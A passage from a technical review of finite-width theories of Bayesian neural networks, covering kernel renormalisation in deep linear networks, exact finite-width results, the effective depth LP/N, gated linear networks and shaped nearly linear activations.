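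They also proved that the critical initialisation of the infinitely wide network stabilises all statistics involving the NTK, to every order in $1/N$. They implemented the complete first-order corrections for arbitrary inputs, apparently for the first time, and compared them with the fourth layer of sampled GELU networks, using a million networks for the NNGP kernel and a hundred thousand for the NTK. The corrected formulas followed the sampled averages from a width of about 20 upwards. That width is impressively small, but with only three layers below the measured one, $L/N$ is still about 0.15, where a first-order formula ought to work.

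### From random networks to trained ones

A theory of random networks can predict which initial variances let signals and gradients survive to the last layer, and how much one network will differ from another before training. It also supplies the prior distribution for the Bayesian calculation. Because $K$ and $V$ do not depend on the labels, these quantities do not determine what a network will learn from a particular data set, or how accurately.

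Roberts and colleagues take the further step of solving the training itself to first order in $1/N$. They expand the trained network around its initial weights $\theta$, here written as if there were a single weight:

$$f(\theta^\star)=f+(\theta^\star-\theta)\,f'+\tfrac12(\theta^\star-\theta)^2f''+\tfrac16(\theta^\star-\theta)^3f'''+\cdots$$

At infinite width, only $f$ and $f'$ matter, and gradient descent ends at the same function as other standard algorithms. At order $1/N$, the second and third derivatives also matter, but higher ones do not. Combined with first derivatives, they determine how fast the NTK changes during training and how fast that rate changes. In *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a talk on the book, Yaida describes the NTK as no longer frozen but "defrosted". The trained output is the kernel regression formula plus terms quadratic and cubic in the initial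 errors, with coefficients that depend on the training algorithm. The randomness enters through the statistics of the NTK and its derivatives at initialisation, which the layer-by-layer recursions provide.

The theory therefore includes feature learning, with strength proportional to $L/N$. Greater depth has the useful effect of strengthening the couplings that let features change, but it also increases the harmful variation between networks at the same rate. Roberts and colleagues use information theory to estimate that an intermediate $L/N$ is best, and find that residual connections raise this optimal value. They expect the first-order theory to describe most practical networks quantitatively, because those networks have a small $L/N$.

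That expectation does not account for the amount of data. The expansion holds the number of examples $P$ fixed while $N$ grows, and its corrections contain sums over pairs and triples of training examples. When $P$ is much larger than $N$, the neglected terms may therefore be large even if $L/N$ is small. First-order corrections also cannot produce some of the learning curves that appear when $P$ is comparable to $N$. The expansion treats feature learning as a small perturbation, which is appropriate for standard scaling with little data but not for a network whose hidden layers change completely. Treating $P$ and $N$ on an equal footing requires keeping the terms of every order in $1/N$ that $P$ can amplify, and deep linear networks are simple enough to allow this.

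## Deep linear networks: the case that can be solved exactly

The weight matrices of a deep linear network multiply out to a single matrix, but fitting the data still gives the weights a complicated joint distribution because the output depends on their product. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, integrated over that distribution in the proportional regime, where the number of training examples $P$ and the width $N$ grow together. They integrate out the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and each step multiplies the kernel by a single number. They call this method back-propagating kernel renormalisation.

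### Removing the weights, layer by layer

Let $K_0$ be the input kernel, with entries $s^2\,x_\mu\cdot x_\nu/d$, and let $K_\ell$ be the empirical kernel of hidden layer $\ell$. Assume that $P$ is smaller than the input dimension $d$ and that the training inputs are linearly independent, so that $K_0$ is invertible.

Start with the readout weights. For fixed hidden weights, the outputs on the training set are Gaussian with covariance $K_L$, so integrating over the readouts leaves

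$$\exp\Big[-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K_L+TI)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(K_L+TI)\Big].$$

The quadratic term penalises hidden layers that make the actual labels hard to produce, and the determinant penalises those that could have produced many other labels just as easily.

Next comes the top hidden layer. Write $h_j$ for the list of $P$ activations that unit $j$ of this layer gives to the training inputs. For fixed lower layers, these lists are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $K_{L-1}$, and

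$$K_L=\frac{s^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N h_jh_j^\top .$$

A sum of this kind follows the Wishart distribution, the matrix version of the chi-squared distribution, with $N$ degrees of freedom. Its mean here is $s^2K_{L-1}$, and its entries fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt N$. Baglioni and colleagues stress one property of Wishart matrices that does most of the work. For any fixed list $t$ of $P$ numbers, the quantity $t^\top K_L t$ has the same distribution as $u\,t^\top K_{L-1}t$, where

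$$u=\frac{s^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N g_j^2$$

and the $g_j$ are independent Gaussians of variance 1. Along any single direction, the random matrix therefore behaves like a random multiple of the kernel below it.

The inverse and the determinant of $K_L$ are not of the form $t^\top K_Lt$, but a Fourier transform turns them into it:

$$e^{-\frac12 y^\top(K_L+TI)^{-1}y-\frac12\log\det(K_L+TI)}\;\propto\;\int dt\;e^{\,i\,t^\top y-\frac12t^\top(K_L+TI)t}.$$

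For each $t$, averaging over the top layer's weights is now equivalent to replacing $K_L$ with $uK_{L-1}$ and averaging over $u$. Undoing the Fourier transform gives the starting expression with this replacement and an extra factor $u^{N/2-1}e^{-Nu/2s^2}$, which is the probability density of $u$ up to a constant.

Since the form has not changed, the same step works for the next layer, and the next. After $L$ steps no weights remain, only $L$ numbers whose product multiplies $K_0$. When $N$ and $P$ are both large, each number settles at its most probable value, and these values are equal. Li and Sompolinsky introduce $u$ as an auxiliary variable and take this large-size limit at every step, with the same outcome. At $T=0$ the effective action for the common value $u$ is, up to constants,

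$$S(u)=\frac{NL}{2}\Big(\frac{u}{s^2}-\log u\Big)+\frac{PL}{2}\log u+\frac{P\,r}{2u^L},\qquad r=\frac1P\,y^\top K_0^{-1}y .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the central equation of the theory:

$$1-\frac{u}{s^2}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{r}{u^L}\Big).$$

The renormalised kernel is $u^LK_0$. At $\alpha=0$ the equation gives $u=s^2$, and the kernel is the NNGP kernel $s^{2L}K_0$.

### Reading the equation

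The left side comes from the prior and vanishes when $u$ has its infinite-width value. On the right, the 1 comes from the determinant and lowers $u$, while $r/u^L$ comes from the fit and raises it. The ratio $\alpha$ sets the weight of the data relative to the prior.

The number $r$ is the only property of the data in the equation. It would be close to 1 for labels drawn from a Gaussian process with covariance $K_0$, so it measures how large the labels are relative to their typical size under $K_0$. The ratio $r/u^L$ makes the same comparison for the renormalised kernel. If $r=s^{2L}$, the labels already have the typical size under the infinitely wide network's prior, and $u=s^2$ at any $\alpha$.

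With one hidden layer, $u$ also has a direct meaning. For fixed readout weights $a$, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance $K_0$ times $\sum_ja_j^2/N$, so $u$ is the mean squared readout weight. One can then rearrange the equation as

$$u=s^2\Big[(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac ru\Big].$$

For $\alpha$ below 1, the data constrain $P$ of the $N$ directions in which the readout weights can vary. The weights keep their prior variance $s^2$ along the other $N-P$ directions, and their average square along the constrained directions is $s^2r/u$.

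Take $s^2=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $r=2$, so that the labels are somewhat larger than the prior expects. With one hidden layer the equation becomes $u^2-0.5u-1=0$, and $u\approx1.28$. With two it becomes $u^3-0.5u^2-1=0$, which gives $u\approx1.20$ and a kernel factor $u^2\approx1.43$. Each layer moves less, but together they change the kernel more. Solving the equation for other cases with the same $s^2$ and $r$ gives these kernel factors $u^L$:

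| $\alpha=P/N$ | $L=1$ | $L=2$ | $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gaussian process) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.93 |

More data per unit of width, or more layers, brings the factor closer to $r=2$, the value at which the kernel matches the size of the labels.

To get predictions, one puts $u^LK_0$ into the regression formulas. At $T=0$, with $k_0$ the list of input-kernel values between a new input $x$ and the training inputs,

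$$\bar f(x)=k_0^\top K_0^{-1}y,\qquad \operatorname{Var}f(x)=u^L\big[K_0(x,x)-k_0^\top K_0^{-1}k_0\big].$$

At $T=0$, width, depth and weight variance only rescale the kernel, which does not change the mean prediction, so they affect only the variance of predictions across trained networks. The expected test error of a single trained network is the squared error of the mean plus this variance. Averaging the predictions of many networks would remove the variance, and with it every effect of width and depth. At positive temperature, the mean also depends on the architecture. Li and Sompolinsky found that the best temperature for some tasks is above zero, especially when $P$ is close to $d$.

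### Width, depth and weight variance

The error changes monotonically with width, and the direction depends on whether $s^{2L}$ is larger or smaller than $r$. If $s^{2L}$ is smaller, as in the worked example, the kernel factor and the error both fall as the network gets wider. Adding parameters then improves generalisation even though every network compared fits the training data perfectly. If $s^{2L}$ is larger, a narrower network does better.

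Li and Sompolinsky tested this by sampling networks with Langevin dynamics at $T=0.001$. In one set of runs, networks with one hidden layer learned 300 examples with 1,000 input variables. The training inputs were random Gaussian vectors, the labels came from a linear rule with added noise, and the test inputs were slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs. As predicted, the error fell with width at $s=0.5$ and rose with width at $s=1.3$.

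Depth brings out a sharper difference from the infinite-width limit, in which only the critical setting $s^2=1$ keeps the kernel steady. At finite $\alpha$ the outcome depends on $s^2(1-\alpha)$. If this is below 1, $u$ approaches 1 as layers are added, at a rate proportional to $1/L$, and the kernel factor has a finite limit:

$$u^L\;\to\;\frac{\alpha s^2r}{1-s^2(1-\alpha)} .$$

The weight variance does not need fine-tuning. If $s^2(1-\alpha)$ is above 1, the factor grows exponentially with depth. Li and Sompolinsky simulated both sides of this boundary with $s=1.35$ and 100 examples. With 200 units per layer ($\alpha=0.5$), the product is 0.91 and the error levelled off with depth, while with 250 units ($\alpha=0.4$), the product is 1.09 and the error diverged.

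Networks with $\alpha$ above 1, which Li and Sompolinsky call narrow, are always on the safe side of this boundary. In these networks $N$ is smaller than $P$. The activation patterns of a layer span at most $N$ dimensions, but the labels are a point in $P$ dimensions, so no choice of readout weights can fit generic labels on top of random hidden layers. Learning must therefore change the hidden weights so that the labels lie within the span. The empirical kernels have no inverse in this case, so the intermediate steps need different equations. The final equation for $u$ is unchanged, because the only inverse it contains is that of $K_0$.

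The error therefore passes smoothly through $\alpha=1$, even though the average inverse of a hidden layer's empirical kernel diverges there. Wide and narrow networks differ most clearly when the weight variance is large. Since $K_0$ is proportional to $s^2$, the predictive variance scales as $s^2u^L$. As $s$ grows, the predictive variance diverges for $\alpha$ below 1, though more slowly than in the Gaussian process, and approaches a finite value for $\alpha$ above 1.

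When the labels are noisy, the error peaks as $P$ approaches $d$. This peak comes from ordinary linear regression. For $P$ above $d$, only one linear function minimises the training error and all the trained networks compute it, so the hidden layers make no difference.

These simulations check the algebra well, since the theory has no adjustable constants, but they use the training procedure that the theory assumes. Li and Sompolinsky also tested ordinary gradient descent with early stopping. The error then rises with width when the initial weights are large and falls when they are small, which matches the theory qualitatively if the initial variance takes the place of $s^2$.

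### Several outputs

For a network with $m$ outputs, for instance one per class, $r$ becomes the $m\times m$ matrix $R=Y^\top K_0^{-1}Y/P$, where $Y$ is the $P\times m$ table of labels, and $u$ becomes an $m\times m$ matrix $U$ with the same eigenvectors as $R$. Each eigenvalue $u_k$ of $U$ obeys the single-output equation, with the corresponding eigenvalue $r_k$ of $R$ in place of $r$.

Suppose the labels of two outputs tend to agree, so that $R$ has eigenvalue 2 for their sum and 0.5 for their difference. With one hidden layer, $s^2=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, $U$ has eigenvalues 1.28 and 0.81. In the basis of the two outputs, its diagonal entries are about 1.05 and its off-diagonal entries about 0.24. Finite networks therefore learn from the labels to correlate the two outputs. Their predictions on a new input have a correlation of about 0.23 across networks, whereas in the infinitely wide network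 they are independent.

The full kernel, which covers all inputs and outputs, is the Kronecker product of $K_0$ and $U^L$. It contains one copy of $K_0$ for each pair of outputs, multiplied by the matching entry of $U^L$. This is the simplest case of kernel shape renormalisation. At $T=0$, this renormalisation still does not change the mean prediction. Because some eigenvalues can rise while others fall, the error need no longer be monotonic in width or depth.

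### Where the labels appear in the hidden layers

The renormalised kernel of a single-output network is just a rescaled $K_0$, with no trace of which examples have which labels. The hidden layers do contain such a trace. To see how it arises, take one hidden layer and fix the readout weights $a$. The output on the training set is $\sum_ja_jh_j/\sqrt N$, and at $T=0$ it has to equal $y$. Given this condition, the average of each $h_j$, which was zero before training, becomes

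$$\langle h_j\rangle=\frac{a_j}{\sqrt N\,u}\,y .$$

Each unit tilts slightly towards the labels, in proportion to its own readout weight. The tilts are only of order $1/\sqrt N$, but in the empirical kernel they enter as squares and add up over the units. Including the slightly reduced spread around the averages, one gets

$$\langle K_1\rangle=s^2\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)K_0+\frac{s^2}{N\,u}\,yy^\top .$$

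The second term has rank one. It raises the similarity of examples with the same label and lowers that of examples with opposite labels. Li and Sompolinsky derived the corresponding result for every layer of a deep network. The label term has the same form in each layer, and its relative strength grows with depth.

With $N=200$, $P=100$, $s^2=1$, $u=1.28$ and labels of $\pm1$, each entry of the term is about 0.004 in size, while the corresponding kernel entry varies by about 0.07 or more from one random network to another. But all 10,000 entries of the term line up with the labels, so together they add about 0.39 to the strength of the kernel along the label pattern. That is an appreciable change in this one direction, since typical eigenvalues of the kernel are of order 1.

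It nevertheless drops out of the mean prediction, because the units are linear. If a unit tilts towards the labels on the training inputs, it also tilts on a new input $x$, in proportion to $\bar f(x)$. The overlaps between the new input and the training inputs therefore gain a term $\bar f(x)\,y^\top$ with the same coefficient as $yy^\top$. When the average kernel and these average overlaps are put into the regression formula at $T=0$, the two additions cancel and the formula again gives $\bar f(x)$. Corrections from feature learning are also hard to see in the test error. For a deep linear network that learns from a teacher network, they appear only from second order in perturbation theory (*Lecture notes*, 2026).

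With several outputs, the hidden kernels amplify some parts of the labels more than others, and they most amplify the part with the smallest $r_k$, which varies along strong directions of the input. Li and Sompolinsky built an example with two binary outputs, one of which depended on an input direction with a tenth of the usual variance. The labels divide the examples into four groups, but the label term in the hidden kernel showed only the two groups defined by the output that depended on the stronger direction.

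They also trained a network with three hidden layers on 100 images of the digits 1, 5, 6 and 7, with four outputs for the digits and two for the groups {1, 7} and {5, 6}. In both theory and simulation, the label term grew with depth, and the distinctions between individual digits faded relative to the distinction between the two groups. Both experiments used $s=0.1$, a strong regularisation that makes the label term stand out. At ordinary weight variances, one would have to average over many networks to see it in the individual entries.

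### Exact results at any width

The step that replaced $K_L$ by $uK_{L-1}$ holds for any width. Large $N$ and $P$ were needed only to fix $u$ at one value, so keeping the integral over $u$ gives an exact result for finite networks. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) proves the result in this form. Before training, the outputs of a deep linear network are a mixture of Gaussians with covariance $u_1u_2\cdots u_LK_0$, where each $u_\ell$ is $s^2/N$ times an independent chi-squared variable with $N$ degrees of freedom. These are the random factors that multiplied a random linear network's signal from layer to layer.

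Training with squared loss gives more weight to the values of $u_1,\dots,u_L$ that make the labels probable. For each set of values, the prediction is ordinary Gaussian process regression. This reduces an integral over more than two million weights to an integral over three numbers for a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. With $D$ outputs, each number becomes a $D\times D$ Wishart matrix, and the theorem requires every layer to have more than $D$ units.

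Finding the most probable $u_\ell$ in this exact formula gives Li and Sompolinsky's equation, which lends more rigorous support to a method from physics. The last step still assumes that the terms involving the data grow in proportion to $P$, which Bassetti and colleagues consider reasonable under suitable conditions on the training set. They also analyse mean-field scaling, where the fit term gains a factor of $N$. The $u_\ell$ then settle at values that depend on the data even if $P$ stays fixed as the width grows.

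Earlier exact results took a different mathematical form. *Exact Marginal Prior Distributions of Finite Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) derives the distribution of a random network's output for a single input. For linear networks it is a Meijer G-function, which appears because this family of special functions also describes products of independent chi-squared variables. For ReLU networks it is a mixture of the distributions of narrower linear networks, one for each possible number of active units in each layer. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) obtains a similar mixture.

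*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) extends the use of Meijer G-functions to trained networks with one output at $T=0$. Its formulas give the complete distribution of predictions for any depth, any widths and any training set with $P \le d$.

A deep linear network computes $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ for some vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers. The data fix the part of $\theta$ that lies along the training inputs. By symmetry, the rest of $\theta$ is equally likely to point in any direction orthogonal to those inputs, so the network can learn only its length. Without hidden layers, this length keeps its prior distribution. Hidden layers make the two parts of $\theta$ dependent under the prior, because both share the factors $u_\ell$, so large weights along the training inputs make large weights in the other directions more probable. The kernel factor $u^L$ is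 therefore essentially an estimate of how large $\theta$ is in the directions without data.

### Depth times data over width

In the earlier table, ten layers with one example for every ten units changed the kernel by about as much as two layers with one example for every two units. Hanin and Zlokapa explain such similar changes with an effective depth after training, $LP/N$, which corresponds to $L/N$ for random networks.

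A short calculation shows where the combination comes from. Let $s^2=1$, write the kernel factor as $u^L=e^{\eta}$, and suppose that there are many layers, each of which changes only a little. A layer that rescales the kernel by $e^{\eta/L}$ has a prior cost of about $\tfrac N4(\eta/L)^2$. The cost of all $L$ layers is therefore $N\eta^2/4L$. Doubling the kernel in ten small steps costs about a tenth of doubling it in one. The data contribute $\tfrac P2(\eta+re^{-\eta})$, and minimising the sum gives

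$$\eta=\frac{LP}{N}\,\big(r\,e^{-\eta}-1\big).$$

Depth, width and the amount of data enter the formula only through $LP/N$. Hanin and Zlokapa proved the equivalent statement for the limit in which $L$ and $P$ both grow but remain small compared with $N$. The formula is also a good approximation outside that limit. For $r=2$ and $LP/N=1$ it gives a kernel factor of 1.455, while the full equation gives 1.450 for ten layers at $\alpha=0.1$, 1.434 for two layers at $\alpha=0.5$, and 1.414 for one layer at $\alpha=1$.

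As $LP/N$ grows, the kernel factor approaches $r$, and the weights in unseen directions come to have, on average, the same squared size as those in seen directions. Hanin and Zlokapa show that choosing the weight variance to maximise the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels, gives the same posterior. A shallow network needs a weight variance tuned to the data to reach this posterior, while a very deep one reaches it with $s^2=1$ for any data. With $s^2=1$ and width proportional to $P$, the evidence is highest when the depth is proportional to the width, and it is exponentially smaller for a network of fixed depth.

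Hanin and Zlokapa present this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks, and call the resulting extrapolation optimal. By this they mean that it has the highest evidence, not that a single network has the lowest test error. In the worked example, added depth raises the kernel factor from 1 towards 2. The variance of the predictions doubles while their mean stays the same, so a single sampled network does worse on new inputs. Calibration improves, however, because the spread between networks becomes a better estimate of how wrong their mean is likely to be.

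### The price of linearity

A linear network cannot represent the rule "the label is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1", however many layers it has. Nor can it fit arbitrary labels when there are more training examples than input variables. To get around this, Li and Sompolinsky suggest passing the inputs through a fixed nonlinear layer and training a deep linear network on the result. They did this in the digit experiment with a layer of random ReLU units. The theory assumes nothing about the inputs, so it applies without change, and $K_0$ becomes the kernel of the fixed layer. They also applied the equation for $u$ to networks of trained ReLU units, by analogy rather than derivation. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) describes later work that uses $LP/N$ as an expansion parameter for nonlinear networks with specially adjusted activation functions.

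At $T=0$, the mean prediction of a deep linear network on top of the fixed layer is still that of regression with $K_0$, a kernel that is not adapted to the task. The network therefore learns no faster from examples than regression with that kernel, even though the fixed layer makes its function nonlinear.

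## Between linear and nonlinear: ReLU by analogy, gated units and nearly linear units

The layer-by-layer integration fails for nonlinear units once it reaches the hidden layers, because it needs activations that are Gaussian when the lower layers are fixed. ReLU activations are not Gaussian, because the unit replaces negative values with zeros. Three responses are to assume that the linear result still holds, to move the nonlinearity into gates that do not learn, or to make every layer almost linear.

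### The linear formula with a ReLU kernel

Li and Sompolinsky made the first of these moves in the same paper as their linear theory. The NNGP kernel of a linear network is $K=s^{2L}K_0$, so one can write the number $r$, which measures the size of the labels, as

$$r=\frac{s^{2L}}{P}\,y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

For a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, they keep this formula and the equation for $u$, but take $K$ to be the network's NNGP kernel. The renormalised kernel is then $(u/s^2)^L K$.

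The only justification for the analogy is that $\text{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for positive $c$, so an overall factor in one layer's kernel carries over to the next, just as in a linear network. This doesn't show that integrating out the weights produces only an overall factor. In a linear layer, the diagonal entry of the empirical kernel for a single input has a relative variance of $2/N$, while in a ReLU layer it is $5/N$. The mismatch may shrink for combinations of many inputs, because sums of many non-Gaussian activations can be nearly Gaussian. A later derivation builds on this.

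Suppose the network has one hidden layer and the data set is idealised, with orthogonal inputs of $|x|^2=d$, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. The ReLU kernel has $s^4/2$ on the diagonal and $s^4/2\pi$ everywhere else. The labels sum to zero, so they are an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s^4(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi})\approx0.341\,s^4$, and $r\approx2.93/s^2$. A linear network would have $r=1/s^2$. At $s^2=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the linear network keeps $u=1$, while the ReLU formula gives $u\approx1.49$, so the predictive variance of finite ReLU networks should be 49% larger than that of infinitely wide ones. The effect changes sign where $r=s^2$, at $s\approx1.31$, so the error should fall with width for smaller weights and rise for larger ones.

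Li and Sompolinsky found this reversal when they sampled ReLU networks with Langevin dynamics at $T=0.001$. For networks with one hidden layer trained on 100 random inputs of 400 variables each, labelled by a noisy linear rule, the error fell with width at $s=1$ and rose at $s=2$. On 100 images of the digits 0 and 1, it fell at $s=0.8$ and rose at $s=1.3$. The formula matched the measured values as well as the trends, even with ten times as many examples as hidden units. The mean prediction did not depend on width. The formula also worked with 200 examples and 100 input variables, which is more examples than a linear network can fit.

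The match fails when a network barely has enough weights to fit its data. With 20 input variables and 300 examples, this happens at a width of about 15, where the number of weights roughly equals the number of examples. The measured error peaks there, but the formula predicts a smooth monotonic curve, and the two agree only at larger widths. With 100 examples and layers of roughly 140 to 200 units, the formula was reasonably accurate for one to five hidden layers and clearly better than the infinite-width limit, but it failed for deeper networks. Li and Sompolinsky expected this failure because a deep ReLU kernel represents all inputs almost identically, and a finite network can preserve some of the lost distinctions only by changing the shape of the kernel, which a single number cannot describe.

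The heuristic keeps all the nonlinearity of the ReLU kernel, so its predictions can be strongly nonlinear in the input. But at $T=0$ its mean prediction is the same as at infinite width, so it cannot account for feature learning. The tests used easy tasks with at most 300 examples, and they provide little evidence about networks that must learn which parts of an image matter.

### Gates that do not learn

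A ReLU unit multiplies its input by a gate, which is 1 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The gate depends on weights that change during training, and this makes the integral hard. Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, fix the gates in advance. They choose $M$ functions $g_1(x),\dots,g_M(x)$ of the original input, for instance functions that equal 1 when the projection of $x$ on a random direction exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. All units in all layers share these gates, but each unit has a separate set of weights for each gate:

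$$h^{(\ell+1)}_i(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{NM}}\sum_{m=1}^{M}g_m(x)\sum_{j=1}^{N}W^{(\ell+1),m}_{ij}\,h^{(\ell)}_j(x),\qquad f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt{NM}}\sum_{m=1}^M g_m(x)\sum_{j=1}^N a^m_j\,h^{(L)}_j(x).$$

The first hidden layer is an ordinary linear layer. The output is nonlinear in $x$ because the gates switch as $x$ changes, but it is linear in the weights of any one layer. With the lower layers fixed, the activations are again Gaussian, and the integration can be carried out.

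With one hidden layer, the network computes a linear function of the $Md$ products $g_m(x)\,x_k$, so it can fit up to $Md$ generic examples. With two hidden layers, products of two gates appear, and the limit rises to $dM(M+1)/2$. Fitting 2,100 examples with 30 input variables takes 70 gates with one hidden layer and 12 with two.

At infinite width, the kernel is the input kernel multiplied by a factor for the gates that two inputs share:

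$$K(x,x')=\Big(\frac{s^2}{M}\sum_m g_m(x)g_m(x')\Big)^{L}K_0(x,x').$$

In the proportional regime, the number $u$ becomes an $M\times M$ matrix $U$. For one hidden layer, the renormalised kernel is

$$\tilde K(x,x')=\frac1M\sum_{m,n}g_m(x)\,U_{mn}\,g_n(x')\;K_0(x,x').$$

The entry $U_{mn}$ is the average of $\frac1N\sum_j a^m_ja^n_j$ over trained networks, just as $u$ was the mean squared readout weight. With $v=\tilde K^{-1}y$ and $g(x)$ for the list of gate values, minimising the effective action at $T=0$ gives

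$$U^{-1}=\frac{I}{s^2}+\frac1{NM}\sum_{\mu\nu}\big[\tilde K^{-1}-vv^\top\big]_{\mu\nu}\,K_0(x_\mu,x_\nu)\;g(x_\mu)\,g(x_\nu)^\top .$$

For a single gate that is always on, this reduces to the equation for $u$. With several gates, the term $vv^\top$ increases $U$ for gates that help fit the labels, and $\tilde K^{-1}$ shrinks the rest. The kernel therefore changes shape in response to the task, which changes the mean prediction even at $T=0$.

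Li and Sompolinsky showed this in an experiment on feature selection. They divided 100 input variables into five groups and gave each group ten gates that depended only on its variables. The labels came from a ReLU network that relied mainly on one group. In narrow networks, the ten-by-ten block of $U$ for that group grew relative to the others, and these networks predicted better than wide ones. In a similar experiment, the labels depended equally on all the variables, so no group stood out for the network to select, and the error fell with width.

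With many random on/off gates at threshold zero, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ have normalised infinite-width similarity $(1-\theta/\pi)^L\cos\theta$ after $L$ hidden layers. At 60 degrees this is 0.33 for one hidden layer and 0.07 for five. As depth grows, the similarity between any two different inputs approaches 0, whereas in a ReLU network it approaches 1. Renormalisation slows this loss of information, but that does not always help. On 600 digit images, the mean prediction of width-500 networks with six gates was more accurate than that of their infinite-width limit beyond one hidden layer, but with eight gates it was less accurate.

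### Several tasks in one gated network

Gates can also separate tasks. Suppose two tasks have the same inputs but different labels, and each task switches on its own gate. With one hidden layer, the kernel is the product of $K_0$ with a two-by-two matrix, as in a linear network with two outputs. If the gates overlap, the examples of one task affect predictions for the other in more complicated ways.

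Li and Sompolinsky trained networks on ten versions of an odd-or-even digit task, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. They measured interference between tasks by summing the absolute values of the coefficients that multiply one task's training labels in the predictions for another. Interference and error both fell as the networks widened from 50 to 1,000 units. Raising the gates' threshold, so that fewer were on at once, also reduced interference, but the error fell at first and then rose, because a network with few active gates is nearly linear.

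In a second experiment, the network had to give conflicting answers about the same images of the digits 0 and 1, some of them scrambled. One task was to name the digit, and the other was to decide whether the pixels had been scrambled. A task signal allowed each of 20 gates with probability 0.75, so the two tasks shared many gates. Narrow networks weakened the kernel entries linking the tasks more than wide networks did, and they made fewer errors. When the gates were fixed, separating the tasks went with lower error in both experiments, but this happened in wide networks in the first and narrow networks in the second. The theory gives the right direction for the effect of width in each case, but only after solving for $U$, and no simple rule replaces that calculation.

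Langevin sampling agreed closely with the theory. Ordinary gradient descent, stopped once the training error was very small, followed the same trends with somewhat different values. On the odd-or-even task without scrambling, gated networks with enough gates did about as well as ReLU networks of the same width. They needed fewer gates when the gates came from clustering unlabelled images than when they came from random directions.

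A gated network keeps the switching of a ReLU network, but its gates do not adapt to the labels. Training can select and reweight the existing gates but cannot create new ones. The theory also assumes that the matrices for the gates stay small compared with the width, and their size grows like $M^L$. With 20 gates and three hidden layers, the largest has 8,000 rows, more than the width of most fully connected networks.

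### Units that are almost linear

Hanin and Zlokapa let the nonlinearity weaken as the network deepens. In *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (2024), every unit applies

$$\varphi(t)=t+\frac{\psi}{3L}\,t^3 .$$

This is called shaping. To shape an odd activation function $\sigma$ with slope 1 at zero, one replaces $\sigma(t)$ with $\sqrt L\,\sigma(t/\sqrt L)$. For tanh, $\psi=-1$. In a network with 100 layers, a unit with pre-activation 2 then outputs 1.97, whereas ordinary tanh would give 0.96. The activation function in each layer differs from the identity by about $1/L$, so the combined effect of all $L$ layers is of order 1.

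At infinite width with $s^2=1$, one layer multiplies the kernel entry for inputs $x$ and $x'$ by $1+\frac{\psi}{L}\big(K(x,x)+K(x',x')\big)$. Repeating this through all the layers gives

$$K_\psi(x,x')=\frac{x\cdot x'/d}{\sqrt{\big(1-2\psi|x|^2/d\big)\big(1-2\psi|x'|^2/d\big)}} .$$

The formula rescales each input according to its length and leaves the angles between inputs unchanged. For tanh and inputs with $|x|^2=d$, the kernel is one third of the linear kernel. If all inputs have the same length, the infinitely wide network can therefore learn only linear functions, so it cannot learn the "exactly one of two inputs" rule. This limitation comes from the choice of an odd activation function. A shaped leaky ReLU, which adds a small multiple of a two-slope function to $t$, changes the angles and makes unrelated inputs gradually more similar.

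Hanin and Zlokapa's main result concerns the joint limit in which $N$, $L$ and $P$ all grow, with $P$ smaller than $d$. For typical data at $T=0$, the trained network is equivalent to regression with $K_\psi$ if and only if $LP/N$ goes to zero. $LP/N$ therefore measures effective depth here, as it does in linear networks. *Gibbs Measures from Deep Shaped Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) extends the calculation to any temperature and interprets $LP/N$ as a critical depth for feature learning. When $LP/N$ stays above zero, the kernel deforms in a way that depends on the data, and the paper gives the resulting features to first order in $1/N$.

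*Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* proves part of this and covers general smooth functions and leaky ReLU. It first lets depth and width grow together while $P$ stays fixed. In this limit the kernel follows a random path from layer to layer, with a steady drift from the nonlinearity and noise from finite width. The paper then lets $P$ grow and proves that, to first order in $LP/N$, the change in the log partition function is the sum of two terms, one from a deep linear network of the same shape and one from an infinitely wide nonlinear network. Width and nonlinearity therefore do not interact until second order. At $T=0$, the mean prediction is that of the infinitely wide nonlinear network, and the variance is larger by a factor of about $1+(r-1)LP/N$, the same first-order factor as in linear networks.

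The 2024 paper, by contrast, finds that the mean prediction moves too. The shift is proportional to

$$\frac{LP}{N}\sum_\mu y_\mu a_\mu\big(x^\top\Sigma x-x_\mu^\top\Sigma x_\mu\big),$$

where $x$ and $x_\mu$ are the rescaled inputs, $\Sigma$ is their covariance and $a_\mu$ is the weight of example $\mu$ when one projects $x$ onto the training inputs. Examples count for more or less depending on how strongly the new input lies along the common directions of the data. The disagreement probably comes from the data. The shift matters when a few directions dominate the inputs, and the 2026 theorem excludes that case by assuming a well-spread spectrum. For nearly orthogonal inputs, the 2024 calculation also reduces to a deep linear network acting on rescaled inputs.

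In linear networks at $T=0$, increasing $LP/N$ always raises the Bayesian evidence, but for a shaped leaky ReLU the effect depends on the labels. With nearly orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$ and labels of $\pm1$, the first-order change in the evidence has the sign of $(\sum_\mu y_\mu)^2/P-1$. For 100 examples, this quantity is $+3$ if the labels are split 60 to 40, so depth raises the evidence, and $-1$ if they are split evenly, so depth lowers it. The layers make unrelated inputs more similar, which makes shared labels more probable under the model.

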